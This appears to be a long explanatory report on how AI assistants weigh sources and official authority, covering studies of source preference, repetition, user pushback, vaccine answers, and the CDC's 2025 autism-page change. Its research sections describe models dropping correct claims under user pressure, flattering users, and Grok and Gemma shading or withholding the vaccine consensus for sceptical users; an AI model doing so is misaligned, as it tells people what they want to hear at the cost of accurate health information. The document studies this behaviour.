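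W also measures the order of the preferences, not their size. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, the preference for governments over social media users was only 3.4 points.

All 13 models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, though neither guarantees accuracy. Academic titles had only a weak effect. This seems to conflict with Mammen and colleagues' finding that models are more likely to follow endorsers with greater expertise, but a title alone does not show that someone knows the subject.

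A developer can't replace the test by asking a model which source it finds more credible. Schuster and colleagues tried this in 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference was stronger than the one its behaviour had shown, and in 38 it was the opposite.

Forcing a model to choose could also create a preference it would not otherwise show. The researchers therefore added the option "Can't be answered", which was arguably the best answer to a question about an invented person. When the claims had no sources, eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%. When the claims had sources, 11 models produced the same ranking as before the option was added.

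### How repetition overturns the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then gave the models one table from a government agency and put more support behind the conflicting claim from social media.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference | Claim that models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
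| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

A second copy of the same user's table changed the models' preferences about five times as much as a second user's name did. This is close to the reverse of how evidence works, since a second user might be another witness, while a repeated table adds no evidence. An assistant could make the same mistake when it reads several websites carrying the same press release.

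Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether a table appeared once or twice, and also told it to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government claim and an unsourced one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model's preference for the government claim also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

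Deleting duplicates before the model reads them would be simpler and would have worked in this experiment. It is harder on the real web, because copies differ in wording and similar pages may come from people who checked the facts separately.

### Separating the badge from the evidence

A well-known institution often has better evidence than an anonymous user, so a model that follows institutions may really be following the evidence. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied the two separately. They asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Each model then wrote a claim that contradicted its own view, and the researchers showed it that claim with one of four sources and one of four kinds of evidence:

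- **Source:** an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian at a community clinic, a professor of epidemiology at Johns Hopkins University, or the World Health Organization (WHO).
- **Evidence:** a pilot study of 24 people, a survey of 380, a ten-year study of 12,400, or a randomised trial of 8,200 that three laboratories had replicated.

This gave 16 combinations for each claim. To isolate the effect of the source's authority, the researchers looked only at the two weaker kinds of evidence and counted how often the professor or the WHO influenced the model more than the Reddit user or the dietitian did. The table averages their results for individual topics.

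| Model | Clearly false claims | Overstated claims | Claims that are reasonable but too absolute | All 12 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31% | 41% | 66% | 46% |
| Grok 3 | 50% | 25% | 44% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 25% | 16% | 34% |

GPT-4o responded to the badge most consistently, although it was one of the two hardest models to move overall. Llama was easy to move on the absolute claims, such as the claim that stretching before exercise has no benefit, but the badge made little difference there. The badge mattered most on the false claim that childhood vaccines cause autism, where the more prestigious source moved Llama further in all eight comparisons. Qwen did not move on that claim under any of the 16 combinations.

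Qi and Lerman conclude that all four models were nearly immune to persuasion on clearly false claims. This result is partly due to their formula, which divides each shift in a model's rating by the product of two numbers from 1 to 4, one for the source and one for the kind of evidence. A four-point shift scores 4 if it was caused by a Reddit user with a pilot study, but 0.25 if it was caused by the WHO with a replicated trial.

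Grok 3's results on vaccines and autism are more worrying. A WHO statement based on a pilot study moved it about one point, while one based on the replicated trial moved it more than four. A Reddit user citing the same trial hardly moved it. Both the source and the evidence affected Grok's answers, which is sensible, but it did not detect that both were invented. On the ketogenic diet, it moved two points regardless of the source or the evidence.

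The results for individual topics call for some caution. Each model argued against a claim it had written, so the models did not all face the same challenge. The evidence was also sometimes ambiguous. For example, it linked ice baths to muscle growth, but it was unclear whether the effect was good or bad. GPT-4o and Grok 3 are also no longer their developers' leading models.

If a model responds too strongly to badges, its developer can reduce that response. Kumar and Chopra did this by removing the internal pattern linked to endorsements by a source, and they detected no loss of accuracy on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

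### What happens when the user objects

An assistant may follow a good source in its first answer but not in its second. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to simulated users who challenged them on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. The users said things like "That's baseless" or "You're not qualified to advise on this".

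The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in under 2%. Their tone was a poor guide to whether they had changed the claim. They apologised, praised the user or expressed agreement in 85% of replies, and 59% of the replies with an explicit apology still kept the claim.

Models differed widely in how often they dropped their claims. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. Keeping the first answer was usually right on the factual questions, because about 96% of first answers were correct. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about whether models correct real mistakes.

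Under pressure, models referred the user to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% about legal advice, but in only 6% of replies to factual questions. The rate was about 14% for political advice, where there is no obvious professional to consult. Telling a user to "ask your doctor" is a weak form of deference, because it names an authority without reporting anything the authority has said. Only 12% of all replies named a specific source, such as the CDC.

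Models kept their advice 9 points more often than average when users questioned the grounds for it, and 7 points less often when users questioned the model's right to give advice. When users question the grounds, a better response would be to cite the evidence so they can check it.

### Vaccine answers for believers and sceptics

Users can also influence an answer before they ask for it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested this with scripted users who revealed their views on vaccines in ordinary conversation, then asked the model for its own position and pressed twice for a direct answer. Five kinds of user ranged from strongly sceptical to strongly accepting of the evidence, and a sixth revealed no view. Six systems gave 5,400 answers, which an AI judge scored from 0 for an anti-vaccine position to 10 for the scientific consensus that vaccines are safe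 and effective.

Five systems largely held to the consensus. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged at least 9.87 for every user who revealed a view, though only 8.44 on its first answers to users who revealed none. Grok 4.3 was the exception, starting at 6.98 with users who had revealed nothing and averaging 5.21 with strong sceptics. It gave its most sceptical answers, averaging 3.71, to moderate sceptics, who accepted some vaccines but distrusted the growing schedule.

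Gemma 4, an open model from Google, declined to take a position in 47% of its answers to strong sceptics, compared with at most 5% of its answers to anyone else. The people who most doubted vaccines were the least likely to hear the consensus, and a test that scored only the positions Gemma took would miss this problem.

GPT-5.5, one of the systems under test, was the only judge for the vaccine scores. However, Timoneda found the same pattern on climate change using two judges. Grok's score there fell from 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing to 6.78 with strong sceptics, and Gemma again avoided answering many sceptics.

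### Whose regulator a model cites

Models that defer to official bodies still have to choose which country's bodies to follow. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) asked 41 models what they would recommend in 19 mental-health cases and searched the 35,055 answers for the names of authorities. The models named the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, in 19.9% of answers. They named other countries' regulators in fewer than 0.1%, although the search covered regulators from six jurisdictions. The sample included five models from the French company Mistral and nine from Chinese developers, so developing a model outside the US does not seem to remove the bias toward the FDA.

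This gap did not appear for bodies that write treatment guidelines. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and "APA" each appeared in about 3% of answers. APA can stand for either the American Psychiatric Association or the American Psychological Association. In answers about therapy, models seldom cited any official body. They called a treatment "evidence-based" in 47% of those answers and the "gold standard" in 26%, without naming who had made that judgment.

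The word after "FDA" was "approved" or "cleared" about nine times in ten. FDA status is useful to an American but may mislead someone elsewhere. All 41 models suggested lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. A patient in another country needs to know whether her own regulator has approved it for that use and whether her doctor can prescribe it.

The researchers used US accounts and American English and named no country, so it was reasonable for the models to assume the user was American. The result shows which sources models follow by default, but not whether they can adapt to a user's country. A developer could add "I live in Canada" to the same questions and count how often the model switches from the FDA to Health Canada. If it rarely switches, it is treating the FDA as the authority for users in every country.

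### Testing a live search

None of these studies tested live retrieval. Schuster and colleagues put short tables in the prompt and clearly marked the source, and Qi and Lerman did much the same with a few sentences of text. The models in the other studies answered without searching the web. In a real search, the ranking determines which pages the model sees, the publisher's name may appear only in the web address, and the model may open a second page to check the first.

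A developer can run the source-swap test inside its own search tool by adding test pages that are identical except for the publisher. It should record whether the search found each page, whether the model opened it, and whose claim the answer repeated, because a failure at each step needs a different remedy. If the search finds the right agency's page for 40% of questions, and the model follows the page 90% of the time when it does, the agency's information reaches 36% of answers. Following the page every time would raise this only to 40%, while finding the page twice as often would raise it to 72%.

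The test also needs questions with known answers, including some that the institution got wrong. If a model follows the institution as often when the institution is wrong as when it is right, the model is responding only to the name. Schuster and colleagues avoided questions with known answers because they wanted to describe the models' preferences, not judge them. They believe that trust in institutions is generally good, but that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda, though Oppenheimer was an individual and Pravda an institution.

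## Checking for institutional error

To find out whether a model can notice an institution's mistakes, a tester needs real mistakes to work with. Critics of deference believe that such mistakes are common and that assistants will make them last longer. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Official and professional bodies sometimes make false or overconfident claims.
2. Assistants repeat those claims.
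3. When assistants repeat a claim, fewer people question it, so the body that made it is less likely to find and correct a mistake.
4. Institutional errors will therefore last longer than they used to.

Nobody seriously disputes that institutions make mistakes. The argument depends on how often this happens, whether assistants repeat the mistakes, and, most importantly, whether repeating them delays their correction.

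### The WHO and airborne Covid-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization tweeted, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets, which fall to the ground too quickly to travel far. An airborne virus also spreads in much smaller particles that can float in a room for hours, so ventilation and masks matter more.

The evidence at the time was mixed. Eleven days before the tweet, a laboratory study had found that the virus could survive for three hours in fine airborne particles, though a machine had produced the particles. The day after the tweet, the Los Angeles Times described a choir rehearsal at which dozens of singers had apparently caught the virus. But Covid-19 seemed to spread less easily than measles, a classic airborne disease.

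In early April, the aerosol physicist Lidia Morawska and 35 colleagues warned the WHO about airborne spread. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter on the subject, and the WHO accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. But it did not call the virus "airborne" on its public page about transmission until 23 December 2021, according to Nature's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022). That was almost 21 months after the tweet. Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, later said it should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier on the evidence it had (Nogrady, 2024).

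In April 2020, an assistant could have noticed that the WHO had called a poorly supported claim a "FACT" and that the dissenters were specialists in how particles move through air, even though it could not have known they were right. It could also have pointed out that opening a window is an easy precaution.

### Advice to keep peanuts from infants

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to infants at high risk of allergies until the age of three. No trial had tested whether this prevented peanut allergy, so the advice relied largely on expert opinion.

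Gideon Lack, a children's allergist in London, began to doubt similar British advice when he learned that Israeli doctors rarely saw peanut allergy. Many Israeli babies eat a peanut snack. In 2008 he and his colleagues reported that 1.85% of Jewish schoolchildren in Britain had a peanut allergy, compared with 0.17% in Israel. The two groups could have differed in other ways, so this did not prove that eating peanuts early prevented the allergy. The Academy withdrew its advice the same year but did not tell parents to start early.

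Lack's team then ran a trial called LEAP and published the results in February 2015. The trial randomly assigned 640 infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until they were five. By then 17.2% of the children who had been assigned to avoid peanut were allergic to it, compared with 3.2% of those assigned to eat it. The original advice was withdrawn after eight years, but it took 17 years for new US guidelines, in January 2017, to recommend nearly the opposite, which was to give high-risk infants peanut from as early as four to six months.

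An assistant in 2001 could have avoided the error by adding that no trial had tested this advice, without having to guess that introducing peanuts early was better.

### Facebook and the "man-made" virus

In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made. It had consulted leading health organisations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*. It dropped the ban on 26 May, citing "ongoing investigations" into the origin of the virus in a revision to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (Rosen, 2020).

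By the time the ban began, several virologists had argued that the virus's genome showed no sign of engineering. But nobody had found the animal that passed the virus to people, and China had withheld important data. The WHO's director-general said in March that all hypotheses remained open. In May, 18 scientists wrote in the journal Science that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident were still viable. On the day Facebook reversed its policy, President Biden said that US intelligence agencies were pursuing rival theories, according to Cyprus Mail's *facebook no longer removes posts calling the coronavirus man made* (2021).

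Facebook was wrong to remove the claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, because it did not have strong enough evidence that the claim was false. But lifting the ban did not show that the claim was true. In August 2021, most US intelligence agencies judged, with low confidence, that the virus had not been genetically engineered. A laboratory could also have accidentally released a natural virus it had collected, so evidence of a leak is not necessarily evidence that the virus was man-made.

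A list of institutional errors should record separately whether the institution was overconfident and whether its critics were right. The WHO's critics were right that COVID-19 spreads through the air, and Gideon Lack was right that feeding infants peanut early helps prevent peanut allergy. Facebook was overconfident when it banned claims that the virus was man-made, but nobody has shown that those claims were true.

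### A hypothesis that AI refuted

A very different example from computer science is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Checking every combination takes about 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant δ above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. Nobody had proved this, but many researchers assumed it when they showed that other problems were hard. Some experts, including Ryan Williams of MIT, had doubted a stronger version.

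*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October 2026 that their AI models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

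A proof like this can settle a question almost at once because it contains all the evidence for its conclusion. Anyone can rerun the check, and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what its authors intended. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses a slightly weaker result that still refutes the hypothesis. He also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses (conditions). An assistant should therefore stop calling the hypothesis plausible but not tell programmers that 3-SAT has become easy.

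Calling a proof "machine-checked" does not guarantee much by itself. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in the proof checker Lean, since fixed, that let a false proof pass. Two projects also claim to have used Lean to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. Arthanari (2026) claims to prove that P equals NP in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*. Mintpath claims the opposite in *p-neq-np-lean*, but assumes two results without proving them in Lean. At least one of them is wrong, and the question remains open. Before overruling the experts, an assistant should read the formal statement, list its assumptions and run a second checker.

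Medicine has no equivalent check, because a trial measures what happened to a sample of patients, and its result may be due to chance. One trial of 1,050 pregnant smokers found that nicotine patches worked no better than a placebo. A later review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies, found that nicotine replacement increased quitting by about 40%, but the benefit disappeared when the reviewers excluded trials that might have been biased. Doctors can reasonably disagree about that evidence for years.

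### How often medicine reverses itself

A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or using an older treatment. For example, national guidelines recommended long compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. A trial then found clots in 10.0% of patients who wore them and 10.5% of those who did not. The patients who wore them also had more side effects.

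*A decade of reversal* (Vinay Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading journal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to more journals, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied a similar method to cancer research.

| Review | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share reversed |
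|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Herrera-Perez and colleagues report a reversal rate of 13% because they divide by all 3,017 trials. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, so they could not produce a reversal.

These percentages don't measure how often medical consensus is wrong. Researchers are more likely to test treatments that people already doubt, as Science-Based Medicine pointed out about the 40% figure. Suppose doctors use 1,000 treatments and argue about 100 of them. If 40% of the disputed treatments and 5% of the others don't work, 85 fail, or 8.5%. But if researchers test 80 disputed treatments and 20 others, they will find that about 33% fail. The reviews also counted a practice as established if guidelines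 recommended it or doctors used it outside trials, even when most specialists had not endorsed it.

Counts of changed verdicts in evidence reviews are similarly misleading at first glance. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) found that Cochrane had changed its verdict on 512 (a third) of the 1,535 questions it had reviewed more than once. In 237 of those cases, the earlier verdict was that there was not enough evidence, so Cochrane had abandoned a firm verdict on at most 275 questions (18%). It had not updated its reviews of another 12,122 questions, and some of those verdicts may be wrong too.

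A developer who used 40% as the error rate would trust challengers far too often. In the earlier example of convincing arguments against a consensus, that change alone would lower the estimated chance that the consensus is right from 83% to 27%.

Most challengers also have a poor record. During the pandemic in which the aerosol scientists were right, other dissenters promoted hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, 27.0% of hospital patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of those given usual care. A Brazilian trial of 1,358 outpatients found no significant benefit from ivermectin. In mathematics, the computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger listed more than 100 attempts to settle P versus NP, none of which experts accepted. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) argues that one attempt, although published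 in a journal, rests on an unjustified assumption about all possible algorithms.

People who challenge the consensus deserve much more attention when they have a completed trial. In *A decade of reversal*, 756 of the 981 articles about new practices found them better than standard care. Journals tend to publish successes, so this share overstates how often new practices succeed, but a good trial is still a far better reason to doubt the consensus than a critic's confidence.

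### Whether assistants copy the errors

Assistants probably repeat most of the errors in current official positions. In Timoneda's test, five of six systems mostly stuck to the consensus on vaccines when users doubted it, and that behaviour doesn't depend on the consensus being right.

AI assistants may also repeat a claim without indicating how weak the evidence for it is. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested how well 22 open models could grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale. The typical model chose the right grade 22% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity was right 47% of the time. The test was somewhat unfair, because most of the claims were single trial results and the models did not see the details that determined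 the grade. Still, a user could not rely on these models to indicate that the 2000 peanut advice had little evidence behind it.

It is less clear that assistants keep repeating errors after an institution has corrected them. Vladika and colleagues found that eight older models gave Cochrane's outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. But each question had three possible verdicts, so random guessing would have given the outdated one about 33% of the time.

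Newer models usually follow a correction they can see. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 old recommendations, shown along with evidence from the updated guidelines. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6% of cases, though it included all the important details in only 77.9%. A small model, Qwen3-4B, kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. Results can be much worse if a model's search finds only the old guidance. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that an outdated document can lead a model to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have been right.

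### How copying could make an error last

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has used computer models to explain how a whole scientific community can settle on the wrong answer. In a simple version, scientists choose between an old treatment that cures 50% of patients and a new one that cures 55%, but they don't know the second figure. Each scientist uses the treatment she thinks is better, then updates her belief with Bayes' theorem, based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.

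Only scientists who use the new treatment produce evidence about it. If one scientist tries it on ten patients, there is about a 26% chance that it cures four or fewer and looks worse than the old one. If everyone sees that result and stops using the new treatment, no one produces further evidence and the mistake becomes permanent. If two groups work separately, the chance that both start with such a bad result is only about 7%.

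Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to reach the right answer. In a 2010 paper he showed that strong initial opinions could have the same benefit, because stubborn scientists keep testing an unpopular idea. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, the disagreement lasted too long. A community does best if its disagreement is temporary. Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which most researchers abandoned after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right.

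Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found that the effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, for example when the treatments are almost equally good and the samples are small. On easier problems, more communication helps.

Assistants could entrench an error only by discouraging researchers from testing alternatives or funders from paying for the tests. Millions of people who get the same summary from an assistant resemble Zollman's highly connected community, except that most of them don't produce evidence as his scientists do. Parents who followed the peanut advice, for example, did not stop Lack from running his trial.

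There is some evidence that AI narrows the range of claims and research topics. Research from 2025 found that newer models make more varied factual claims than older ones but less varied claims than a web search, according to *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026). When the research institute Ai2 used AI to simulate a year of AI research, the simulated papers were less diverse and less novel than the real ones. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 41 million scientific papers and found that AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics, but their data covers decades of AI tools, most of them very different from today's assistants. None of these studies measured how long errors last.

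Assistants could also help end errors sooner by spreading corrections faster. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each month of exposing a wrong recommendation. Exposing it takes 20 months on average, and if doctors then need another 12 months to change their advice, the error lasts 32 months. If assistants reduce the monthly chance to 4% but spread the correction in one month, the error lasts 26 months. With these numbers, assistants make errors last longer only if they reduce the chance of exposure by more than about 35%. The argument that assistants entrench errors is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is strongest where assistants influence what researchers study.

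### The backdated test

A developer can test whether an assistant would have noticed an error at the time. The developer chooses an official claim and a past date, then collects the main documents on both sides that existed by then. For the WHO's tweet, a file dated 1 May 2020 would include the laboratory study, reports of the choir outbreak and the arguments against airborne spread. The assistant answers from this file alone, and the developer scores whether it expressed doubt and whether it identified the weak point in the official case.

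The test must also include claims that later proved correct, or an assistant that doubts everything will get a perfect score. *A decade of reversal* offers a nearly balanced set, with 146 practices that trials reversed and 138 that they reaffirmed. Suppose an assistant flags 110 of the reversed practices and 40 of the reaffirmed ones. It has caught 75% of the errors, and 27% of its warnings are false alarms. But if only 5% of the official claims it encountered in everyday use were wrong, about 88% of its warnings would be false alarms. A developer should therefore adjust the results for a realistic error rate before deciding how readily the assistant should warn users.

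A bigger problem is that current models already know how these old disputes ended, and telling them to forget does not work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to forecast events using only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training ended and some afterwards. The models did better on the earlier events, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. Their written reasoning seldom mentioned anything from after the 2023 cutoff, so a tester could not have detected the leak by reading it.

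A date alone can be enough for a model to recall an outcome. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% in particular quarters, without giving them any economic data. Six of seven modern models did better than models trained only on earlier text. Some models that could not have known most of the outcomes also beat chance, because they associated certain periods with growth. Testers should therefore compare a model with one that cannot know the answer, rather than with random guessing.

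Researchers can train such models by leaving out everything written after a chosen date. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes versions with up to 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *SciTBERT* (2026) offers a separate science model for each year from 2013 to 2025, though these analyse text rather than write answers. Both kinds can show whether a file contained enough evidence to justify doubt, but they are much less capable than current assistants, so they can't show how a leading assistant would have handled it.

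No published study appears to have run the full test on official advice. The closest is *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), in which a model estimates the probability that a scientific hypothesis is true as it receives one piece of evidence after another. The researchers measure each change on a logarithmic scale:

weight of evidence = ln[p_after / (1 − p_after)] − ln[p_before / (1 − p_before)]

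For example, a rise from 50% to 73% has a weight of about 1. This measure helps separate the effect of new evidence from the model's starting probability. It doesn't completely solve the problem, since a model that has memorized the outcome may also give more weight to evidence that points towards it.

A developer could ask its assistant now how likely each of several hundred current guidelines is to change, and what reasons there are to doubt the guideline. It could save the answers and score them as new trials appear. The results would take years, but the assistant could not have memorised them.

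## Handling an official source that reverses itself

The WHO took almost two years to call Covid-19 airborne. In November 2025, by contrast, the CDC abruptly dropped its position that vaccines do not cause autism, a position most specialists still hold. Any assistant whose source policy ranked the CDC above other bodies then had to change its answer or depart from the ranking.

### The old wording and the new

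The CDC used to state on its public web page *Autism and Vaccines* that studies "have shown that there is no link" between vaccines and autism. It later revised the page to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* reports that, according to CDC officials, political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services devised the change without the agency's relevant experts. Kennedy, who had promoted the idea of a link between vaccines and autism before he became health secretary, later said he had ordered the change himself.

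A department spokesman called the CDC's change to its messaging on vaccines and autism a "common-sense update" and argued that studies had not definitively ruled out a link. The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that researchers in seven countries had carried out more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people. Its president said the studies clearly showed no link, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

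The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk. According to a footnote, the heading stayed because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, whose support had helped Kennedy win confirmation. An assistant that retrieved only part of the page could have quoted the CDC in support of either position.

### The evidence behind the change

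The CDC relied mostly on old evidence. It listed official reviews from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021, which found too little research to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The 2021 review found no new studies on the question.

The CDC also discussed a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, which found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders. The CDC highlighted one result from the study's supplementary tables, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per extra milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. A single result like this is weak evidence. Even if no real effect exists, researchers who make 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of finding at least one "statistically significant" result.

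The department was right that the old wording covered more than researchers had tested directly. The best evidence concerns the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and the CDC conceded that official reviews had found strong evidence of no association between that vaccine and autism. Evidence on the other infant vaccines is less direct. For example, the old page cited a 2013 study in which children with and without autism had received the same total amount of antigens, the substances in vaccines that trigger an immune response.

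But no study could meet the standard of ruling out any possible link between vaccines and autism. Suppose researchers compare 500,000 vaccinated children with 500,000 unvaccinated ones and find autism in 2% of each group. Allowing only for chance, they could rule out an increase to more than about 2.06%, but not a smaller one. Families who refuse vaccines may also differ from other families, and a larger study would not remove those differences.

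Larson (2025), a vaccine researcher, sent the department a formal request to correct the page. Her best objections concern small samples. The CDC had written that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children believed vaccines played a role, but the survey had only 77 respondents. The study that reported a tripling of risk after the hepatitis B vaccine included 33 children with autism, nine of them vaccinated. Her objection that the 67% figure was missing from one of the Danish charts fails, because the CDC had cited a different chart.

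The CDC also noted that autism diagnoses had risen along with the number of infant vaccines. The Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements* reports that many researchers attribute the rise to broader definitions and better diagnosis. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) adds that doctors often first identify autism between 12 and 24 months, when children also receive several vaccines. Parents can easily mistake that timing for cause and effect.

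### How authority split in 2026

The dispute soon spread from one web page to the whole childhood vaccine schedule. Kennedy had already dismissed every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory board and appointed replacements, some of them prominent vaccine sceptics. After the department cut the schedule in January 2026, the Academy and other groups sued. Axios reported that the department accused the Academy of serving donors that make vaccines, while some smaller medical groups praised the cuts.

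A federal judge later blocked several of the changes, according to Swenson and Binkley's *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines* (2026). On 10 August President Trump signed an order calling for new recommendations and for splitting the MMR vaccine into three shots, although separate shots are not available in the United States. The order also presses states to loosen their requirements, according to Mosbergen's *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (2026). KFF expected little immediate effect, because courts had blocked similar actions and more states were setting their own policies (*The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, 2026).

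The CDC edited its autism page again in July, and Cassidy then agreed to support the nominee for CDC director. Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* that the page still described "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's research had not yet produced evidence of a link by mid-August. An assistant that learned about the January schedule but not the court ruling would now give parents the wrong official advice, even if it aimed only to repeat the government's position.

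Many paediatricians stopped sending families to the CDC, and some wrote their own guidance. In *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, Brown (2026) interviewed John Snyder, a Massachusetts paediatrician who had relied on the agency for 30 years and now calls it "a completely unreputable source". His judgment goes further than the evidence requires, because a bad page about autism is a reason to check the CDC's other vaccine advice but a much weaker reason to doubt its count of measles cases.

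The new wording also affects people who read it. CIDRAP News' *Words matter* describes an experiment, published in *Science*, in which 2,989 US adults were divided into groups that read the old CDC text, the new text or, as a control, neither. People who read the new text judged vaccines riskier, were less inclined to get recommended vaccines and trusted the CDC less. The effects were similar across political parties. The experiment did not track whether participants got vaccinated, but it suggests that an assistant repeating the new text would probably make some users more afraid of vaccines.

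### What assistants told people

Kennedy expects AI to weaken the authority of experts. At a summit in September 2026, he said it would let Americans "fact check their own medical advice", according to *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026). Zeke Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist, replied that AI draws on the medical literature, so its users still get medical expertise. A department spokeswoman said Emanuel was describing only "one narrow use" of the technology, and that Kennedy wanted people to compare their own health data with the evidence.

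On the day of Kennedy's speech, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that draws on more than 29,000 official sources (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News and found both correct and incorrect answers (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. A chatbot that uses only official sources cannot offer an independent second opinion on official advice.

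An AI assistant that relies on government sources can still contradict the officials in charge. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot used CDC material to counter Trump's claim that the country required "72 jabs" for children. It explained that the agency issues guidance rather than requirements, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. Government archives hold years of work by career staff, and a new leader can change them, though not all at once. CIDRAP News reported that the CDC had removed scientific reviews of vaccines from its website when it changed the autism page.

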